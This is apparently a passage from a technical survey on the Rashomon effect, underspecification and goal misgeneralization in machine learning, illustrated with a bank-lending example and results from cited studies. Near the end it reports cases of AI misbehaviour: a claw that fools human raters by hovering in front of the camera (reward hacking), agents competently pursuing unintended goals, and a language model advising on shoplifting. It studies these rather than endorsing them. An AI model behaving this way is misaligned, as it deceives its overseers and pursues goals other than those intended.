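Semenova and colleagues prove that pattern diversity is at most 2e(1 − e) + 2ε, where e is the best model's training error plus ε. The 2ε term is unnecessary when e is below ½. The average of 1 − aᵢ is the patterns' average error, which is at most e, and a(1 − a) is concave, so diversity cannot exceed the first term. For the bank, this tighter limit is 18% without noise and about 30% with 10% of labels flipped. Noise therefore allows more disagreement but doesn't guarantee it, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have no lower bound.

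They therefore tested the effect by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets. At each noise level, they made 25 noisy copies of each data set and recomputed the Rashomon set of sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees and the number of distinct patterns both rose. Pattern diversity also rose on most of the data sets but stayed about the same on FICO and Bar, probably because their labels were already noisy. This is the best evidence that label noise increases both the size of the Rashomon set and the disagreement within it, at least for small trees scored by error rate. The result may not carry over to exponential loss, where a single badly misclassified outlier could largely determine which models count as good.

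Rudin infers that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where labels contain little noise, as in image recognition, although the image classifiers D'Amour described differed widely on stress tests.

### Noise in the features

In ridge regression, adding independent noise with variance λ to every feature raises the expected squared error of a model with weights w by λ‖w‖², which has the same effect as raising the penalty on the weights from C to C + λ. Semenova and colleagues limit the hypothesis class to weights satisfying ‖w‖² ≤ L/(C + λ), where L is the largest loss they allow, and prove that the Rashomon ratio rises with λ.

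The volume of the Rashomon set falls, however, and the ratio rises only because the hypothesis class shrinks faster. For example, with two uncorrelated features of variance 1, if noise raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the area of the Rashomon set falls by 21% and the area of the hypothesis class by 75%, so the ratio roughly triples.

This kind of noise can also remove some of the conflict between models. Suppose income and job tenure have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount repaid. Without noise, the best model that uses tenure alone has a loss only 0.003 above the overall minimum. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to both features raises this gap to 0.031, because the errors partly cancel in a model that uses both. If ε is 0.02, the tenure-only model then leaves the set.

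### Large sets contain simple models

In their earlier study of Rashomon curves, Semenova and colleagues asked what follows from having a large Rashomon set. They considered a simple class F₁ inside a more complex class F₂, such as linear models with a few whole-number weights inside the class of all linear models. Their argument assumes that every good model in F₂ has a model from F₁ within some distance d, and that moving a distance d changes the loss by at most K·d for some constant K.

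The *packing number* is the largest number of models in the Rashomon set that are all more than 2d apart. Balls of radius d around these models do not overlap, and each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many different simple models as the packing number. If the centre of a ball is near the edge of the Rashomon set, its simple model may be just outside. Choosing only centres whose loss is at least K·d below the limit ensures that their simple models are in the set.

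The bank's two correlated features, without the added noise, give a small example. The Rashomon set is a thin ellipse with a half-width of 0.10 and a half-length of 1.41. If the simple models are those whose weights are both multiples of 0.1, every pair of weights is within 0.071 of a simple model. About 15 circles of that radius fit side by side in the ellipse, which guarantees at least that many simple models. A direct count finds 47 in the set.

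This theorem doesn't apply directly to the error rate, because a tiny change in a classifier's score can reverse a decision and raise the loss from 0 to 1. Semenova and colleagues also give a version that works with any bounded loss but assumes that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 has about a 99.5% chance of including a good one. They call this example artificial, since nobody chooses a simple class at random. This version also requires a fairly large Rashomon ratio. At the ratios of about 10⁻³⁷% that they measured for deep trees, the simple class would need more than 10³⁹ models. In practice, the result depends on how well the simple class approximates the complex one, which volume alone doesn't determine.

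### Correlated and missing features

Raising the correlation between income and tenure from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the area of the Rashomon set by seven, as calculated earlier, but it doesn't increase how much the models' predictions can differ on the training records. In least squares, the excess risk δᵀGδ is also the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the best model's. For every model in the set, this average is at most ε, whatever the correlation. With ε at 0.02, a typical difference is at most 0.14 standard deviations of the amount repaid.

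The extra models matter for unusual applicants. An applicant in the farming district might have a tenure one standard deviation above average and an income one below. If the features are uncorrelated, a good model's prediction for this person can differ from the best model's by at most 0.2 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.99, it can differ by up to 2.0. If the features are exact copies, such as age in years and age in days, the volume grows without adding any new predictions, because every applicant's two ages match.

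A missing feature can act like label noise, because outcomes can look random without the feature that helps determine them. In the 100-point example, the label is positive if exactly one of two features is present. There are 16 possible rules that use both features, and only one makes no errors. Without the second feature, only four rules remain: always predict positive, always predict negative, follow the first feature, or do the opposite. Each misclassifies 50 points, so all four tie for best. With ε set to zero, losing the feature raises the Rashomon ratio from 1/16 to 1, and two of the tied rules disagree on every point.

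### Small samples

Ganesh and colleagues distinguish two ways data lose information about the world. Some outcomes are random given the recorded features, and more records of the same kind cannot change that. A finite sample also represents the training distribution imperfectly, but more or better data can reduce this error.

A small sample lets some poor models into the set by luck. Suppose a model's true error is more than 1 percentage point above the limit for the Rashomon set. By a bound that Semenova and colleagues use in their earlier study, the chance that its training error is still within the limit is at most

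exp(−2n · 0.01²).

The bound is 82% for 1,000 records, 14% for 10,000 and 0.005% for 50,000. It applies to one model chosen in advance, so excluding every poor model from a class that contains billions of them may take far more data.

Collecting more data does not eliminate models that are truly within ε of the best, but it lets the analyst lower ε. With 10,000 test applicants instead of 1,000, the uncertainty in the bank's 9% error rate falls from ±1.8 percentage points to ±0.6. An analyst who matches ε to this uncertainty therefore gets a smaller set.

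Sample size is still a poor predictor of the Rashomon set's size across different problems. Xin and colleagues found about 106 million good trees for a data set of 169 records, but only one for the voting data, which had 435 records.

### Networks with more weights than they need

Large networks enlarge the Rashomon set in two ways. Duplicate weight settings, such as reordered hidden units, add volume but no disagreement.

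A network can also be flexible enough to fit the same records with many different functions. In linear regression, for example, if the bank has 10 records and 20 features, the weights can change in at least ten independent directions without changing any prediction on those records. All the resulting models have the same training loss, but their predictions can take any value for a new applicant whose features are not a linear combination of those in the records.

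The inductive bias of training may favour a small part of this set, so the networks the bank trains can agree with each other much more than the networks in the full set do.

### Constraints, including fairness

If the limit on the error rate stays fixed, adding a requirement to the hypothesis class can only remove models from the Rashomon set. But if the requirement excludes the best model and the analyst measures ε from the best remaining one, the limit rises. Suppose only C, D and E in the bank's table of five models treat two groups of applicants equally. Requiring equal treatment raises the best training error from 8.0% to 8.9% and changes the set from A, B and C to C and D. The number of good models falls from three to two, but the ratio rises from 60% to 67%. The limit on discrepancy, twice the baseline's error plus ε, rises from 17% to 18.8%.

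In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) reports that Long and colleagues (2023) showed fairness interventions can make individual decisions more arbitrary, and describes the cause as an expansion of the space of alternative models. The higher discrepancy limit could be one reason, since a less accurate baseline leaves more room for other models to disagree. Fairness requirements do not always have this effect, since Singh and Castillo's models had such requirements and still mostly agreed with each other.

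### Preparing the data and adjusting the scores

When one outcome is rare, analysts often balance the training data by copying rare cases, deleting common ones or creating artificial cases between similar rare ones. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, tested ten such methods on 21 data sets where the common outcome was 1.5 to 130 times as frequent as the rare one. They trained various tree-based models on each version of the data and kept those within 0.05 of the best. They measured discrepancy and *obscurity*, the share of good models whose prediction for a person differs from the baseline's, averaged over everyone.

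All ten methods raised both measures, and the increases over the unbalanced data were statistically significant. One likely reason is that models trained on very unbalanced data predict the common outcome for almost everyone, so they mostly agree. Balancing makes them predict the rare outcome more often, and they can predict it for different people. Some of the reported discrepancies are around 75%. If the tolerance applied to the error rate, discrepancies that large would require the baseline to be wrong about at least 35% of cases, so the tolerance probably applied to some other measure of performance.

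Cavus and Biecek also filtered out features that had no statistically significant relation to the outcome. They conclude that filtering plays a critical role in reducing multiplicity, but their tests do not support such a strong claim. Typical discrepancy is lower after filtering in the plots, but there was no significant difference in discrepancy (p = 0.88) or obscurity (p = 0.78) in the main tests. There was a significant difference in obscurity in a further test that accounted for the balancing methods, but Cavus and Biecek interpret it as an increase.

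Disagreement can change even if the set of models stays the same. *Calibration* adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of applicants with a predicted risk of 20% default. Cavus selected good models for nine credit data sets and calibrated each model separately. Poorly calibrated models agreed more afterwards. When the models were already well calibrated, the adjustment could fit random variation in a small calibration sample. This increased disagreement by moving applicants across the 50% threshold in some models but not others.

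The table lists the effects on size and on disagreement separately.

| Condition | Size of the Rashomon set | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label noise, same class | Grows or stays the same | Ambiguity and discrepancy cannot fall; diversity usually rose in tests |
| Simpler class | Ratio usually rises; number of good models may fall | No general rule |
| Noise in features, ridge regression | Volume falls; ratio rises | Can fall |
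| Correlated features | Volume rises | Limited on training records; can be large for unusual inputs |
| Missing feature | Ratio can rise | Can rise |
| Smaller sample | Can grow, especially if ε reflects uncertainty | Can rise |
| Duplicate weight settings | Volume rises | No change |
| More weights than records | Grows | None on training records at ε = 0; can be unlimited on new inputs |
| Fairness requirement | Can grow or shrink | Can rise |
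| Balancing | Not established | Rose with all ten methods |
| Filtering features | Not established | No clear effect |
| Calibration | Same models | Fell for poorly calibrated models; could rise for well-calibrated ones |

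## Underspecification: disagreement outside the training distribution

Correlated features and surplus weights can allow equally good models to agree on the training records but disagree on unusual applicants. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with similar expected loss on the training distribution. The pipeline is the whole procedure, including the data, the hypothesis class, the optimiser and the test on held-out records. Underspecification becomes a problem when those models behave differently on some other distribution, because the test on held-out records cannot distinguish between them.

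### A definition with two distributions

Let P be the training distribution and Q another one, such as applicants from the farming district. Write R_P(f) and R_Q(f) for a model's expected loss on each. A pipeline is underspecified with respect to Q if it can return two models f and g that are both within ε of the best expected loss on P, while

|R_Q(f) − R_Q(g)| ≥ Δ

for some Δ much larger than ε. An analyst can also replace the gap in loss with the share of inputs from Q on which f and g disagree. That version needs no labels, and it catches models that make different errors at the same rate. Both versions count only models that training can return, not the whole Rashomon set.

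Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that near-optimal models stay near-optimal under Q if Q is close enough to P, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) of at most ε²/8. With 0–1 loss and natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that such a shift changes any model's error rate by at most ε/4, so it changes the gap between two models' error rates by at most ε/2.

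This condition is very strict. Suppose a share s of the bank's new applicants comes from a district unlike anything in its records, and the rest resemble the old ones. The divergence is −ln(1 − s), or about s for small s. With ε at 0.01, the condition holds only if at most one applicant in 80,000 comes from the district. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all applicants and does not limit how much good models disagree about the few from the district.

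### How far a prediction can move

In the least-squares example, let δ be the change in weights from the best model. A good model satisfies δᵀGδ ≤ ε, so its predictions on familiar data differ from the best model's by a root-mean-square of at most √ε. When ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 standard deviations of the amount repaid, whatever the correlation r between income and job tenure.

For a single applicant with features x, the prediction changes by xᵀδ, which equals the product of the vectors G^(−1/2)x and G^(1/2)δ. The second vector has length at most √ε, so the largest change that any good model can make is

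max |xᵀδ| = √(ε · xᵀG⁻¹x).

For an applicant at x = (1, −1), with income one standard deviation above average and tenure one below, xᵀG⁻¹x equals 2/(1 − r). The prediction can therefore move by at most √(0.01 × 2), or 0.14, if the features are uncorrelated, and √(0.01 × 200), or 1.4, if their correlation is 0.99. At a correlation of 0.99, an applicant with both features one standard deviation above average resembles the training data, and the prediction can move by only 0.10.

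The square root of xᵀG⁻¹x is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual an input is after allowing for the correlations between features. For the applicant at (1, −1), it rises from 1.4 to 14 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.99. In this example, a good model's prediction can differ from the best model's by at most √ε times that distance.

If income and tenure are uncorrelated in the farming district, a good model's predictions there can differ from the best model's by a root-mean-square of 1.0, ten times the limit on familiar data. Even simple good models can differ a lot. If each feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount repaid, as before, the income-only and tenure-only models are both in the set. For the applicant at (1, −1), the income-only model predicts a repayment 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the tenure-only model predicts one 0.8 below.

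D'Amour and colleagues found a real case of this in genetics. Genetic variants come in clusters of highly correlated neighbours, and analysts usually keep one variant from each cluster when they build a linear model of a trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. All performed about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The models' performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British, and a model's rank on the British test set barely predicted its rank in this group (rank correlation 0.135). The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data but no better on the other group.

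### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues could not describe the set of good neural networks with a formula, so they retrained the same system with different random seeds and compared the results on stress tests. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

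Of the alterations reported for this network, accuracy varied most between copies on pixelated images. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for reduced contrast, 0.7 for motion blur and 0.3 for changed brightness. Accuracy on ordinary test images was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on any of the altered ones. A larger network with far more pretraining did better on average but had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with reduced contrast.

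Some of the spread in test scores is luck, because the test set is finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, removed this part by subtracting the variance that would arise if a network's errors on different images were independent. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the remaining standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with sketches. The networks were therefore even more alike on familiar images than their raw test scores were, and the differences on sketches were real. Choosing the seed with the best test score is almost useless as a result. When Jordan ranked networks for another image task by their accuracy on half of the test set, the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half.

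The seed still explains little of the fall in accuracy on pixelated images. All 50 networks did much worse, by about 56 points on average, while the seed typically moved the result by two or three. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that every well-fitting model shares. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse, and retraining would not have solved the problem. But finding the same failure with every seed does not rule out underspecification, because the optimiser's inductive bias may steer every run away from models that have the same training score but do better outside the training distribution.

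The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but not for the new one. Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier also varied within groups defined by skin type. Chance could easily explain the variation in three of the four groups tested, and the p-value in the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests. D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They found that training did not determine how much the model relied on the timing of lab tests, which reflects hospital routine as well as the patient's condition.

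In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared BERT's pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the training examples. On new examples from MNLI, the source of the training data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

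McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This works for many ordinary pairs, but "the judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the judge". On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, no copy got more than 4% right. The uniformly low accuracy on passive sentences suggests a common bias in the procedure. The wide range on swapped sentences shows that training did not determine whether a copy would use the shortcut on them.

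McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that attract the optimiser equally, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. Later work supports part of this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used sentence structure were in one low-loss region of weight space and those that relied on the shortcut were in another. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test on copies of a larger BERT, varying the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. Both seeds affected the results, and accuracy on MNLI was almost unrelated to accuracy on HANS.

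Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer kind of model, a language model that transcribes speech. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B with six seeds, starting every run from identical weights. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the best score on the training source had the worst score on Common Voice. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Fine-tuning from shared weights may produce less disagreement than training from scratch, but it can still leave a great deal.

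### Cheap mistakes from noise and from missing coverage

In tasks involving photographs, sentences or speech, the input usually determines the right answer. Rudin expects a weaker Rashomon effect in these tasks because their labels contain little noise. Her argument works better for familiar inputs, and the experiments above, which seem to contradict her, mostly concern unfamiliar ones.

A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose the bank's hypothesis class is flexible enough to make a separate decision for each type of applicant. Let p(x) be the share of old applicants who are of type x, and q(x) the probability that such an applicant repays. The best model approves a type if q(x) is above ½ and refuses it if q(x) is below. Reversing that decision raises the expected error rate by

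p(x) · |2q(x) − 1|.

A model stays in the Rashomon set as long as its reversals add no more than ε to the loss in total. A reversal can add little loss because the outcome is close to a coin flip (noise) or because the type is rare in the training distribution (missing coverage). The table compares an invented type of each kind.

| | Type A: noisy | Type B: rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old applicants | 10% | 0.4% |
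| Share who repay | 52% | 100% |
| Error added by a reversal, old applicants | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Decisions changed, old applicants | 10% | 0.4% |
| Error added where the type is half of all applicants | 2 points | 50 points |

With ε at 1 percentage point, a good model can reverse either decision. Reversing the decision for type A changes 25 times as many decisions among old applicants as reversing it for type B, but it lowers accuracy only slightly in any district, provided the repayment rates stay the same. An applicant of type A may still object that her refusal was arbitrary. Reversing the decision for type B barely changes accuracy among old applicants, but greatly lowers it in a district where type B is common.

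Without noise, each type either always repays or never does. The factor |2q(x) − 1| is then 1, and reversing the decision for a type raises the error rate by exactly that type's share of applicants. Good models can therefore differ from the best one on at most a share ε of familiar applicants, which matches the earlier bound on discrepancy for a baseline without errors. At ε = 0 they agree on every type that occurs in training. But if a type never occurs, p(x) is zero and reversing its decision leaves the error rate unchanged. Both decisions remain possible at every ε, however many records the bank collects from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for cases in which some relevant combination has no chance of appearing in the data.

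In most hypothesis classes, what a model learns about one type limits what it can predict for another. In the regression example with uncorrelated features, the data determine both weights closely, so the model can extrapolate to an applicant absent from the training data. The data therefore provide coverage if they distinguish between the models in the class, even if they don't include every possible input. The class must also be right, because a precisely fitted straight line extrapolates badly if the true relationship is curved.

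### Disagreement without any noise

D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the model class is correct and the data contain no noise. They simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. A disease with β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. In the model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. When they fitted the model to the early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search started. Data from later in the epidemic, or on how long patients stay infectious, would help distinguish such cases, but exact counts of early infections would not help much.

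D'Amour and colleagues' theoretical result also uses labels without noise, here a linear function of the input. They analysed networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained. As the numbers of records, features and hidden units grow in fixed proportion, two networks with different random first layers converge to the same expected error on the training distribution, but their predictions are barely more similar than that shared accuracy requires. For either network, they could find a small shift, applied equally to all inputs, that roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other's. Because they chose the shift to harm that particular network, the theorem shows that equally accurate networks have different weak points, but it does not show that ordinary changes in the data will expose them.

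In a similar case for agents, Gross and colleagues compared taxi policies that had all imitated a single optimal policy, which gave them a consistent training signal. The policies still diverged on longer tasks.

Rudin's claim is more plausible for familiar inputs, though the evidence there is mixed too. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet test images, which is a lot for a problem with supposedly fixed answers. Two copies of the larger network disagreed on 6.4%. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, the rates were 51% for ResNet-50 and 25% for the larger network. The larger network's lower disagreement on both sets is expected, because it is more accurate and accurate models cannot disagree much.

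A low error rate limits disagreement on familiar inputs, and the absence of noise only makes a low error rate possible. A network can still get hard images wrong because it had too few examples or too little capacity, and different copies can get different images wrong. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on small photographs, and 36% of them classified one particular test image correctly. The label was the same each time, and only the seed varied. Rudin's argument from noise therefore explains one source of multiplicity on familiar inputs and does not apply to inputs that training leaves out.

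Missing coverage calls for different data, and more data of the same kind may not help. Ginjala and colleagues found some evidence of this in gaps in word error rates between groups of speakers. When they increased the training set from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the variation between seeds rose by 37%. At 460 hours, the seed affected these gaps more than a large change in audio compression did on 23 of 30 measures. After they added 500 hours of more varied recordings, the number fell to 6. Adding these recordings changed both the amount and the variety of data. A test that held the number of recordings fixed suggested that variety was responsible, but the result was not statistically significant, so the cause remains uncertain.

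### What the standard measures miss

Ambiguity, discrepancy and pattern diversity all measure disagreement over a particular list of records. If those records come from the training distribution, the measures give noisy types a large weight and rare types a small one, as in the table. Using a held-out test set instead of the training records, as Banerjee and colleagues do, guards against memorisation but does not change these weights, because the test set usually has the same gaps. If there is no noise and ε = 0, a class that can fit every record has an ambiguity and a discrepancy of zero and a Rashomon Capacity of 1, the minimum. Its best-fitting models can still disagree completely in the farming district.

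Two other measures, the Rashomon volume and model class reliance, do respond to the correlation between income and tenure, though duplicate weight settings also raise the volume. Model class reliance responds because shuffling creates mismatched applicants, on whom models disagree even when they agree on real ones. This sensitivity is a drawback when describing existing customers but useful to someone worried about new ones. The conditional version of model class reliance removes most of it.

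The simplest remedy is to still define the Rashomon set on the old records but count disagreements on new inputs. This requires no labels, so the bank could do it with applications from the farming district years before it learned who repaid. If two good models disagree there, at least one of them is wrong about each disputed applicant, and the bank knows where to collect outcomes first. Agreement is less informative because all the good models may share an error, as the BERT copies did on passive sentences.

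Without inputs from the new distribution, an analyst can still test for behaviour that should hold everywhere. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) runs such a test on a model of prostate-cancer risk. It checks whether the average predicted risk consistently rises or consistently falls as a single feature changes, where medical knowledge implies that it should. Two models with the same test accuracy can differ on this check, which gives the analyst a reason to prefer one of them.

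## Goals as the thing left undetermined by training

If two good classifiers disagree about whether an unfamiliar applicant will repay, one of them is wrong, but two good policies that act differently in an unfamiliar situation may both be competent at different tasks. The bank's payment policy and arrears policy earned the same return until the new loan option arrived, and after that each kept doing its own task well. Training had determined how the policies acted in familiar situations but not which goal they would pursue in a new one.

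### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) consider an agent trained on a reward function R, which they call the intended objective, and then placed in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably there but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward function, R′, which they call the behavioural objective.

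To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Either it acts to maximise some reward function, or it is a *device*, which follows a fixed rule with no aim. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Its probability under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d),

where η is a prior over reward functions R in the first line and over devices d in the second. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev, on average, for its trajectories there.

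Langosco and colleagues checked this on a small grid, where each candidate reward function gives 1 point for reaching one particular cell. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere. They constructed both policies to be clear cases. They acknowledge that in complex environments a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

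They also never specify how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out. For its own purpose, that paper calls performance detrimental if it is worse than what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The arrears policy meets this definition because it loses the bank money, but an agent that misses every coin in a game does not, because it is no worse than no agent.

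In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. They call a model capable of a task if developers could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one.

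On this account, the feedback in training is correct, but several goals are consistent with it. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating an arithmetic expression. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model asked for their values before answering. The examples fit both the goal of asking for whatever is unknown and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. When given the expression 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

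The two definitions can classify an agent differently when it cannot do what its developers intended. Suppose a delivery robot keeps driving to a customer's old address after she has moved to an upstairs flat, and the robot cannot climb stairs. The robot is goal-directed and earns little reward, so it meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Their extra condition seems right, because correcting the robot's goal would not get the parcel delivered.

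### Lost capability and wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in the same trained agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

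A wrongly specified reward causes a different problem from goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. The claw instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, so the human supervisors rewarded it. Such an agent scores highly on the reward function that trained it, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on that function.

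| Failure | Competent in the new situation? | Return under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of capability | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Yes | High |

The last column can be hard to fill in if the reward came from people's judgements. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocuous questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But the developers had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters might have rewarded the harmful answer too, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave open whether it was.

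The type of failure also affects which remedies work. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen and one that scores the outcome. Better predictions normally reduce capability failures, but if the scoring model is biased, they can make matters worse because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

### A corridor with a coin

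A minimal example is a corridor with five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A run ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5. The agent can see where a coin is, and in training the coin is always in cell 5. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ of 0.9.

Four reward functions are worth comparing. One gives 1 point for reaching the coin, another gives 1 point for reaching the right end, and a third gives 2 points for reaching the coin. The fourth gives 1 point for the coin plus a *shaping term*,

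γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

for every move from cell s to cell s′. The *potential* Φ is a number attached to each cell, here 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 therefore earns an extra 0.9, and stepping out of cell 4 again costs 1. That cost comes one step later, so it is worth 0.9 at the time of the first step and cancels the gain exactly.

The table shows the return from walking straight to either end.

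| Reward function | Coin on the right: walk left | Coin on the right: walk right | Coin on the left: walk left | Coin on the left: walk right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Twice the coin | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Coin plus shaping | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In training, walking right is best under all four. Doubling the reward does not change which behaviour is best, because it doubles every return. The shaping term does not change it either, even though it rewards the agent for a first step to the right when the coin is on the left, because the shaping terms over a whole run add up to −Φ for the starting cell, whatever the agent does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with proving that such terms preserve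 the optimal policies in every environment, provided the potential is zero wherever a run ends.

That guarantee assumes a fixed discount factor. If γ fell to 0.5 but the shaping term still used 0.9, pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever would earn 0.53, more than the 0.5 earned by fetching a coin from the left end.

Moving the coin to cell 1 creates a distinguishing situation, because reaching the coin and reaching the right end now require different behaviour. An agent that walks right then earns 0 under the intended reward instead of 0.9. Starting the agent in cell 2 with the coin still on the right is also a new situation, but it is not distinguishing because both goals still require walking right.

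The corridor involves three many-to-one relations that are easy to confuse. Many reward functions can make one policy optimal, many internal mechanisms can produce one policy, and many policies can earn the same training return.

### Many rewards for one policy

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer the reward function behind an observed policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy.

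Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity about the reward function from ambiguity that matters. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling it, never affect behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour elsewhere, such as one that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the right end. For rewards that depend only on the state reached, in runs that never end, Amin and Singh prove that only positive scaling and adding a constant are harmless in every environment and at every discount factor. Shaping terms fall outside this class of rewards, but they are equally harmless at a fixed discount factor.

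New environments can resolve experimental unidentifiability. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a cell y on the way is too, but less so. Moving the walls shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. In their simulations, which used mazes of 100 cells with the best cell worth 10 points, even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 points on average. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows, in a related theorem, that observing two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities narrows down that function.

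Observing more runs of the same training environment would not distinguish the coin reward from the right-end reward in the corridor, because with the coin on the right they give identical points for every possible move. They differ only where the coin is on the left, and Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour in training places no constraint on the rewards of moves that can't occur in training. They also show that changing the environment's dynamics can be enough to separate rewards that were equivalent before. For any reward function, there is another that has the same optimal policies in training but takes arbitrary expected values wherever the transition probabilities have changed. This result requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to.

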